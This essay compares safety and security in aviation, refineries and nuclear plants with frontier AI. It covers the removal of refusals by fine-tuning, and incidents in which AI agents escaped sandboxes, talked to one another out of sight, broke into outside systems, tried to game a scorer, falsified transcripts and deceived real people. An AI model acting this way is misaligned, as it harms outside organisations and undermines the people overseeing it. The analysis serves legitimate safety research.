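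On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit during the cruise. The co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and kept the door locked until the aircraft hit the ground in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, concluded that he had planned to kill himself.

Regulators had required stronger cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and this one could withstand small-arms fire and grenade fragments. It also had a safety feature. If the pilots fell unconscious, a flight attendant could type an emergency code on a keypad outside. A buzzer would sound in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody responded, the door would unlock for five seconds. But a pilot could override the code by moving a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes. Without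 an override like this, a hijacker could have forced an attendant to reveal the code and walked in.

The system could therefore deal with an attacker outside the cockpit or unconscious pilots inside it, but not with a conscious pilot inside who wanted to crash. During the descent, the cockpit recorder picked up one buzz from the keypad, four calls on the intercom and five bursts of what sounded like violent blows on the door.

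The door also defeated an existing safety measure. Aviation medicine tolerates a small risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other pilot can take over. The BEA pointed out that this works only if the other pilot is in the cockpit and the incapacitated one isn't deliberately endangering the aircraft. It suggested that the tolerated risk of missing a mental disorder that could lead a pilot to do this should be at least 100 times lower than usual.

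According to the BEA, regulators had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit and had assumed that security threats outweighed safety concerns. Yet the BEA did not recommend a different door. It considered fingerprint access for the crew, a key that a pilot would take when leaving, and moving the door so that a toilet was on the protected side. It judged that these ideas either weakened security or added cost with little or no security benefit, and that an attack from the cabin remained the greater danger.

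Investigators and regulators disagreed about another remedy, keeping two crew members in the cockpit at all times. The European regulator EASA recommended this soon after the crash. The BEA accepted that it might help but declined to endorse it, Fortune (2016) reported, because a second person had not prevented earlier crashes that may have been suicides, including the loss of an EgyptAir jet with 217 people in 1999. The extra person might also be a security risk. EASA had said there was no evidence that giving cabin crew temporary access to the cockpit had caused any incident, according to FlightGlobal, but it concluded that the greatest room for improvement was in other areas, such as the medical assessment of pilots.

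The medical history supports that judgement. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but nobody told the aviation authorities. The co-pilot did not report his illness either, and the BEA thought he probably feared losing his career. It therefore recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness and measures to reduce the financial cost of losing a licence. The investigators left the security measure in place, despite its part in the disaster, and asked for safety interventions aimed at people authorised to be in the cockpit.

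### Conditional dependence: the TRITON malware

Some industrial plants have separate controllers that protect people when other equipment fails. In 2017, attackers broke into these controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery in Saudi Arabia. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, lists Russia as the suspected sponsor of the group responsible.

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the attackers entered the refinery's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall, and worked their way towards the industrial equipment. On 2 June, their malware, now known as TRITON, accidentally shut down one safety controller and stopped the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the plant after a week, which gave the attackers two more months inside. On 4 August, six controllers shut the refinery down again, this time for ten days. The company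 lost about $938,000 in revenue. The attack caused no physical damage, though Dragos, an industrial security company, believed it could have caused major damage and killed people.

A controller that an attacker can reprogram can't be relied on to prevent an explosion, so the refinery's safety depended on its security. In a review of methods for analysing safety and security together, Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević make the general claim that a safety-critical system with a network connection isn't safe unless it is secure. This makes security necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a refinery that no hacker could enter might still explode because of a corroded pipe.

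In the same incident, a safety measure also helped security. The controllers' redundant processors check one another, and the August shutdown began when their code failed a comparison. Engineers normally use redundancy to protect against faulty equipment, but here it also exposed tampering. A more careful attacker might have passed the check, as Eve passed Bob's simple checksum, so luck as well as good design protected the refinery.

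In June, investigators trained to look for accidents mistook an attack for a mechanical fault, which was a reasonable explanation for a controller that had stopped working. Idaho National Laboratory judges, with the benefit of hindsight, that the refinery could have understood the attack in less than ten days if staff had recognised the warning signs. The attack was not fully understood until November. An AI company could make the same mistake if it treated every strange answer from a model as a flaw in training and never asked whether someone had altered the model.

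Dragos thought the malware was too specific to its target to pose much immediate danger to other plants, but warned that other attackers could now copy the approach. Plant owners had previously thought of safety equipment mainly as a defence against accidents, and now had to add attacks on it to their threat models.

### Medical devices and nuclear plants

The regulation of medical devices in the United States shows that safety can depend on security for years before manufacturers have a specific duty to provide it. The Food and Drug Administration's quality rules already required manufacturers to manage the risks of their designs, which in principle included the risk that a hacker could change the dose from an infusion pump. But Qi and colleagues report that the agency had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and that Congress followed with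 legislation in 2022. In their view, the existing safety framework had not been enough to make manufacturers include security in their risk assessments.

The case shows that companies can comply with a general safety duty for years without treating a particular threat as part of it, which is a reason to name the threat explicitly. It doesn't show that a broad duty could never cover security, since a stricter regulator might have read the old rules to include it.

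In the nuclear industry, safety and security can reinforce each other. Clements and StJohn-Green argue in *Safety Versus Security* that computer security has become vital to safety as plants adopt programmable equipment, and that safety analysis should inform computer security. A safety engineer knows which pumps and valves must work to keep a reactor cool, and a security team can use that knowledge to decide which controllers to protect first.

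Physical protection can also serve both safety and security. A thick concrete building around a reactor holds in radioactive material after an accident and makes an attack from outside harder. But nuclear plants also face conflicts like those of the cockpit door. Guards want few entrances and slow checks, while firefighters want to reach the reactor quickly. A plant has to settle such conflicts in advance, which it can't do if its safety and security staff plan separately. According to Qi and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that the safety and security communities would benefit from working together more closely and sharing what they know. This advice doesn't support merging the two functions or dropping either one.

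*Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* proposes defence in depth as a principle that safety and security already share. It means using several layers of protection so that a single failure doesn't lead to disaster. The principle is sound, but the layers have to protect the same people from the same danger. Layers that protect against theft, for example, don't help a user whose chatbot gives her the wrong dose.

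### How far the comparison with AI holds

Government agencies compare AI to these older technologies. For example, Qi and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST tells those managing AI safety risks to take cues from transport and healthcare. Some people doubt that AI is similar enough for the comparison to be useful.

The isolated networks that security specialists want for model weights resemble the cockpit door. The aircraft's designers had a good security reason to give whoever was in the cockpit the final decision on entry, and that choice mattered when the threat came from inside. An isolated network can keep a thief out, but it does little about an authorised employee or government that uses the model to harm people, and it could slow intervention if the danger is inside. A developer that builds one has to decide who can enter, or cut the power, when the person in charge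 of the model is the problem or when an AI agent is misbehaving.

Hosted models are open to an attack much like TRITON. Their filters and account monitoring run on the developer's computers, so an intruder who controls those computers could switch off the safeguards without stealing the weights. Changing a single setting might be enough, such as the one that disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for its contractors. These safeguards therefore depend on hardening, as the refinery's controllers did.

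Safety and security measures can also conflict at AI companies. Kolb and colleagues mention sensors that help engineers monitor a power plant but give hackers more ways in. Similarly, storing conversations to look for signs of distress makes a break-in more harmful to users, but deleting them quickly leaves a company's safety staff with little to study. Kolb and colleagues also describe attackers who set off a fire alarm to unlock a door. An attacker could similarly misuse a switch that lets a developer shut down a dangerous model everywhere, cutting off every hospital that relied on the model.

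The most disputed conflict is between secrecy and outside scrutiny. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue that openness, including open weights, can improve safety because independent researchers can examine models and more people can fix the problems they find. For example, some commercial content filters don't reveal how confident they are in each decision, so outsiders can't calculate standard measures of their accuracy. The paper also acknowledges that open systems have serious gaps in their defences. It came out of a meeting co-hosted by Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of openness.

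Publishing the weights would set s to zero in the three-route model, so the benefits to ordinary users would have to outweigh what criminals and states could do with the weights. For a weak model, they may well. For a dangerous one, a developer could instead let vetted outsiders examine the model on its own machines, without giving them a copy. Like moving the cockpit door behind the toilet, this eases the conflict at some cost and inconvenience. The developer would still decide who examines the model, which is part of what advocates of openness object to.

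The comparison is weakest for theft. A refinery's safety controllers stay at the refinery, so the attackers had to defeat them there, and their mistakes shut down the plant. A thief who has copied a model's weights can try repeatedly to remove its safeguards by retraining it in private, and failed attempts will not shut anything down or alert the developer. An AI model can therefore be easier to separate from its safeguards than a dangerous machine is from its safety equipment, which makes theft a greater threat to safety than these cases suggest.

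Fault trees also work better for machines than for general-purpose models. An engineer can list the ways a lock might fail and estimate how often each occurs, but nobody can list everything a chatbot might say to hundreds of millions of people. Fault trees usually assume that basic failures are independent, which is doubtful for a model because all its users talk to copies with the same faults. Unlike a lock, an AI agent might also look for ways around its own restrictions.

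Engineers have studied how safety and security interact in refineries, aircraft and reactors because attacks on them can cause accidents. Many conversations with chatbots, by contrast, involve no security problem, so the relation that matters most for their users may be independence, which leaves the fewest incidents to learn from. American regulators of medical devices began with a duty to make devices safe and later had to add an explicit duty to make them secure. To protect chatbot users, a legislature that begins with securing model weights would have to do the reverse and add an explicit duty to make the product safe.

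## How the two interact in frontier AI

Premise 4 is that safeguards on a hosted model do not constrain a thief who has the weights. This is clearly true of filters and account monitoring. Whether it is true of refusals trained into the weights depends on how much retraining costs and how well it removes them.

### What thieves have to undo

In experiments on earlier models, retraining a model to remove its refusals was cheap and effective. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish describe retraining Meta's open-weight model on one graphics processor for less than $200. Afterwards it refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two standard tests, and it kept its general abilities. The same year, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues described retraining GPT-3.5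 Turbo without having its weights, through a service OpenAI offered its customers. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, were enough to break down the model's refusals, and even ordinary training data weakened them somewhat.

Frontier models are now much larger, so retraining one takes more hardware. An intelligence service has that hardware, but a small criminal gang might have to rent it. A 2026 experiment suggests that further training can still change a large model's trained behaviour. Anthropic further trained one of its large models on 80 sets of tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems, tried to get round safety monitoring, and gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy an automated grader. The original model behaved far less badly in the cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic was studying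 cheating rather than theft and gave no cost, so the experiment doesn't show how cheaply a thief could do the same.

Some of a product's good behaviour comes from outside the model's weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes testing how often a model tried to compromise the computers around it during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Thieves who took the weights would get neither the instructions nor the software. They could write their own instructions, but would have little reason to make them cautious.

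Premise 4 therefore holds for thieves who are willing to retrain the model. Those who run it unchanged will still meet its trained refusals.

### Two standards behind one promise

Individual developers' policies separate guarding a model from preventing its misuse, as Stelling and colleagues' scheme does. Anthropic's ASL-3 consists of a security standard, which protects the weights, and a deployment standard, which limits the help users can get with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes a similar division. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists security controls separately from safeguards against malicious users and against misaligned models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets separate goals for security (theft and sabotage), safeguards (dangerous use) and alignment (harm that a model does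 on its own).

A developer has to meet both standards to promise that extremists can't use its model to build a weapon. Its safeguards have to work wherever extremists might get access to the product, and its security has to keep them from getting the weights. This is the criminals' route in the three-route model. If each condition had an independent 95 per cent chance of holding for a year, the developer would have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, and perfect security would raise this only to 95 per cent.

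The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover 133 million contractor conversations. Anthropic's security standard was in force throughout those conversations, but it could not make up for the missing filters. Protection against misuse by that group therefore depended on trained refusals and the contractors' good intentions.

The security side also has a gap, because ASL-3 measures are not designed to stop states from stealing model weights. A state that stole the weights might share them or have them stolen in turn. An extremist group unable to steal the weights from Anthropic could then obtain them indirectly.

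### Making stolen weights less dangerous

Developers would have less to fear from theft if a model's weights stayed harmless after retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried to build such models. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker's retraining and adjusted the weights so that the simulated attack made less progress. The resulting models withstood many of the attacks the team tried.

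A separate team, Qi, Wei and colleagues, then tested this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to an attack's setup could defeat the protection. Developers can train a model only against attacks they have thought of.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success by removing dangerous knowledge instead of training a model to withhold it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. By the researchers' measure, the filtered models did more than ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after training.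 The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use the missing dangerous information when it is supplied in the model's input, as a search tool might do. A thief with the right documents therefore has less to overcome than the retraining results suggest. The models they tested were also far smaller than frontier models, which might be able to infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

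Filtering suits knowledge that weapon-makers need and most other people don't. Fraud requires fluent writing, and hacking requires an understanding of software, so a developer that filtered out either ability would ruin the product. In the three-route model, r, the share of harm that tamper resistance stops after a theft, could be well above zero for biological weapons and close to zero for fraud. Security and safety measures can substitute for each other to some extent against biological weapons, but hardly at all against fraud.

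### When anyone can download the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer keep them confidential, and deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies. The developer also loses its filters, account monitoring and ability to correct faults in versions that other people run. Some companies that run the model for customers may add their own filters, but nobody can make criminals who run it do the same.

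One way to judge such a release is to assume that the safeguards will fail, as OpenAI did before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for "High" capability in both fields. The case for release was therefore that even an abused version could do little that was new. That case gets harder to make as models improve, and a developer may misjudge what attackers will later achieve with better techniques.

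Anyone who will face attackers using open-weight models has to prepare for them, even if they don't use AI themselves. A hospital can install software updates promptly, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can check what its customers order. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be able to do what its own models did to Hugging Face in July 2026. If so, securing OpenAI's weights gives defenders only a little more time to prepare.

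The same measures also give a government that invests in them some protection if weight security fails and a model is stolen. They do not help a person who downloads an open-weight model and asks it for medical advice.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The July break-in grew out of behaviour that began in May, when OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release. The models acted inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI meant many of them to work alone and offline. But they found ways to leave one another messages through a shared internal service for installing software, and then used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem didn't know how much it mattered.

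On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI's security team treated this as a security incident and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages. The company then restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. OpenAI's staff had fixed the damage without understanding the cause, as the refinery engineers did when they blamed a mechanical fault for the TRITON shutdown.

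In ExploitGym, the test they restarted, an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Two work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test's automated scorer worked, so that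 they could make cheating look like a genuine solution. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents also took over part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Between 13 and 19 July, they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to their discovery. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

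According to Wijk and colleagues, 533 agents were active on the message board while the attack was growing, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Some agents that found the board called the activity unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Many of those that joined recognised that they were acting outside their task. One hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO", treating that message as if it were permission from OpenAI.

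### The AI Security Institute's 122 test runs

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), each agent had to break into a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, so they did not have to escape to get online. It also switched off the developers' filters for cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the 122 runs also acted against people and organisations outside the test.

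The worst of these runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent decided that a public software project belonged to its target, submitted malicious code, and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Someone else, suspicious of the code, opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said it was narrowly avoided in several cases. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules and worked with AISI to notify the users the agents had contacted.

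AISI ran seven models, and the results varied considerably between them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

All of them had internet access, so access alone can't explain the difference. But the numbers are small, and a less capable model may have failed to think of an attack. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond it. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

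Anthropic investigated by restarting models from points in the original transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning that the attack could hurt real people cut the rate from 83 to 13 per cent if given before the attack began. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent if the researchers added clear evidence that the developers were real.

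AISI researchers ran separate experiments in simulated copies of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often convinced itself, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

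Anthropic had meanwhile found three break-ins by its own models, which it disclosed on 30 July. The models had reached real organisations' computers during an outside evaluator's tests. The evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, and the models had been told they had none. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

### Would better containment have been enough?

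Researchers disagree about the main cause of the Hugging Face break-in. Some regard it as a cybersecurity failure that stronger barriers and monitoring could have prevented, according to RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026). Others consider it an alignment failure and think developers must train models not to pursue such aims. The incidents at all three companies and institutes involved both kinds of failure.

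| Incident | Failures of containment | Failures of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The sandboxes shared a service that could reach the internet, key monitors were not running, and staff missed early signs | Agents cheated, persisted with impossible tasks and adopted one another's goals |
| AISI's tests | Internet access was open, and nothing monitored the runs live | Agents deceived real people and explained away signs that they were real |
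| Anthropic's three break-ins | Internet access was open by mistake, with few other barriers behind it | Models took harmful actions to complete a narrow task |

The case for containment is strong if the aim is to prevent these particular incidents. A sealed network would have stopped AISI's agents and the models in Anthropic's three cases. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had such monitors in July but did not run them on this test.

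OpenAI's claim deserves some caution because the company already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring, so the monitor had an easier task than it would have had in July. An alert also helps only if people understand it and act. OpenAI's staff had already seen signs of trouble in late May and early July but restarted the tests. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

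A developer also can't be sure that a sandbox is sealed. OpenAI had tested this one, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The agents were also learning to interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. These were aimed at the automated scorer rather than human investigators, but anyone who relies on transcripts to supervise a model has reason to worry about both kinds of deception. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a model's invalid excuses can make its behaviour harder to monitor.

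What people want from agents also limits how far developers can contain them. An agent that books travel or repairs software needs access to other people's systems. The developer can restrict that access but can't remove it entirely and still sell the service.

Alignment training alone would not have been enough either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. If each of 20,000 agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking an outside system, the chance of at least one attack would be about 86 per cent. If the agents could communicate, one that found a way out could show the others. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

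Containment and alignment are partial substitutes. An attack on outsiders requires both a model that attempts it and a sandbox that fails to stop it, so strengthening either safeguard reduces the danger from a weakness in the other. But both safeguards can fail for the same reason. A persistent and highly capable model is more likely to attempt an escape when it gets stuck on a task, and more likely to succeed.

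The same network controls and monitors can keep out a foreign spy and contain a misaligned agent, but their purpose still affects their design. A company defending against spies can assume that its own workloads are trustworthy, while OpenAI now has to treat its workloads as possible attackers. The overlap is still the best evidence in frontier AI for the view that the line between security and safety is too blurred to be useful.

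### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Tighter security can also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them only under new conditions. Evaluators must normally cut the sandbox off from the internet, check that the agent can in principle solve the task, tell it what it may and may not do, and monitor each run live. These conditions are sensible, but the pause temporarily reduced outside scrutiny, and tests without internet access may underestimate what a model could do with it.

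Critics of secrecy also complain that companies control what evaluators publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' account. The investigators spent six days at the company, saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions that they pointed out. METR accepted stricter terms for a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

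Both companies seem to have used their powers sparingly, but the public learned this only because the evaluators were free to say so. A company facing a more damaging finding might act differently. Security concerns can justify letting a company withhold a diagram of its network, but they are a poor reason to let it veto an unfavourable judgement. The BEA, for example, did not need the airline's permission to publish its findings on the Germanwings crash.

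One reply is that outsiders can work inside the secure area. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. This removes much of the conflict for one evaluator at one company, but it helps less with the many independent researchers who, as François and colleagues argue, could find more faults if they had the weights.

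Defenders of secrecy can reply that every outsider with access gives attackers another possible way in. METR (2026) reports that it had two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data but failed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that can examine unreleased models needs protection close to the developer's own, which a small non-profit may struggle to afford. Working on the developer's premises and computers avoids some of that cost.

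### Where the engineers came from

Security and safety can compete for staff even when they don't otherwise conflict. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences, and this work took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training new models to working on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

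Anthropic says the extra staff came from product development and model training, and that some of them went to safeguards. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused some training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, which it says significantly set back its research. In both cases, the main trade-off was between speed and protection of any kind. A smaller company, or a government agency with no product engineers to move, might have to take security staff from its safety teams.

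Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and tightened the isolation of its own workloads. But it acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where its models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic says its internal security played no part in those break-ins. Stronger protection for its own network would have done little for the organisations its models attacked, because the attacks came from a network run by someone else.

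## The case for putting national security first

Someone can accept that hardening leaves gaps like these and still think a government should put national security first. One argument for this view is about theft, another is about the race with China, and a third is about the best use of scarce experts. They rest on different premises, so refuting one doesn't refute the others.

### Security as a precondition

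In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length collection of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. He expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In one essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that safety work depends on security:

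1. A rival can steal an AI model, which is only a large file, and the techniques for building it, which an employee could pass on in conversation.
2. American AI companies can't stop a state that makes this theft a priority.
3. A thief can use the model without its safety measures.
4. Theft would also end America's lead, and with it the time available to make superintelligence safe.
5. Safety work is therefore wasted unless the companies are secure.

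Aschenbrenner states the conclusion almost that strongly, writing that protective measures are "for naught" if a terrorist or rogue state can steal the model. To support premise 2, he cites a security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights of an AGI even after an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought only something close to a government project would reduce the chance below 10 per cent.

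He thought research secrets needed protection sooner than model weights. Stealing GPT-4 would have done China little good in 2024, but the techniques companies were then developing might be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Premise 4 is about the time available for safety work. He believed a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He most feared that China would steal a model capable of AI research just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

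Others have developed the argument since. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former state hackers and special forces operators, about how the United States could set up and secure a national project. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post, adds that an attacker can cause a catastrophe through sabotage, without stealing anything.

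Events have only partly confirmed Aschenbrenner's predictions. He expected American companies to leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, and public evidence doesn't establish whether this had happened through espionage by June 2026. Officials have documented large-scale distillation, but distillation works through the products companies sell, so locked buildings and vetted staff would not have stopped it. His fear of insiders looks better founded. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake American companies, though he did not say that a state was behind it. The urgency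 of security also depends on how soon AGI arrives. Aschenbrenner thought 2027 was possible, but Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) objected that his assumptions needed more scrutiny.

Even if every premise is true and safety work is useless without security, it doesn't follow that security is useful on its own, let alone that it can replace safety work.

"Wasted" is also too strong. Aschenbrenner is right that the criminals in the three-route model can ignore a product's safeguards once the weights leak. But the safeguards still protect ordinary users. A patient who asks the developer's chatbot about her medicines has the same protection even if a spy has a copy of the model in another country.

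Aschenbrenner doesn't treat security as a replacement for safety work. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the collection, he says that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion or by devoting much of its computing power to alignment. Security would give a government time for safety work, but that time would be wasted if the government didn't do the work.

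Companies need strong security before they build a dangerous model, but safety research takes years and has to start before the secure facilities are finished. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security strong enough to keep out state attackers would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. Anyone who wants security for the sake of safety therefore has a reason to make sure that safety researchers can still work inside those facilities.

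### Leadership as protection

Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). In his view, coming second would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and coming first would help the government to deal with them. President Trump has resisted tighter regulation for a similar reason, arguing that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. Their position amounts to this:

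1. The country that leads in advanced AI will have a large military and economic advantage.
2. A hostile state with that advantage would endanger Americans and could impose its own terms on them.
3. Rules that slow American developers make it more likely that such a state will lead.
4. These rules therefore increase the total risk, even if they prevent some harm at home.

Aschenbrenner illustrates the first premise with the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it lost 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He thinks superintelligence could compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of a year or two might be just as decisive. He doubts a treaty could remove the danger, because each side would fear the other was about to break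 it. He would instead have a leading America enforce safety rules on other countries, as it did when it offered them peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on weapons.

Clayton doesn't oppose safety measures as such. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he rejected a pause in September but compared AI to aviation, where the government promoted the industry and its safety at the same time. He also said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harm from AI. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet that supports the administration's approach, adds that big AI companies may want regulation because they expect to control the regulators. The argument is therefore strongest against new rules that delay developers and protect few people.

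Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that giving up safety rules for speed makes countries less secure. He points out that the trade makes sense only if the extra speed becomes a lasting lead, the rules cause enough delay to matter, and a lead with few safeguards adds more security than it takes away.

His figures suggest that leads don't last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and in 2024 it attracted almost 12 times as much private investment.

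However, people's preferences between chatbots are a poor guide to how good the models are at hacking or weapons research, and the figures are more than a year old. Even a lead of months could be decisive if it came during an intelligence explosion. Abiri also attributes the shrinking lead partly to leaked weights and a break-in at OpenAI, the problems Aschenbrenner complains about. This supports the case of Abiri's opponents, because better security might have made the lead last longer.

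Abiri is more persuasive on whether a lead without safeguards makes a country secure. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) notes that, according to Anthropic, people in China, Russia and Iran have used Claude for purposes such as hacking, surveillance and fraud. If American companies lead with poorly safeguarded products, rival countries can gain the same capabilities by signing up for them.

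The same article, by a scholar of international relations, argues that slowing American progress would slow China's too. Chinese companies have perhaps a tenth of America's computing power, so they rely on distilling American models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compares this to a speedboat pulling a water-skier, who slows down when the boat does.

An American slowdown would hold China back only while Chinese researchers depend on distilling American models. If American companies paused for long enough, Chinese researchers could catch up by distillation and then continue on their own. Better security against distillation would also reduce that dependence, which would weaken this particular case for slowing down.

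### Do safety rules cost a lead?

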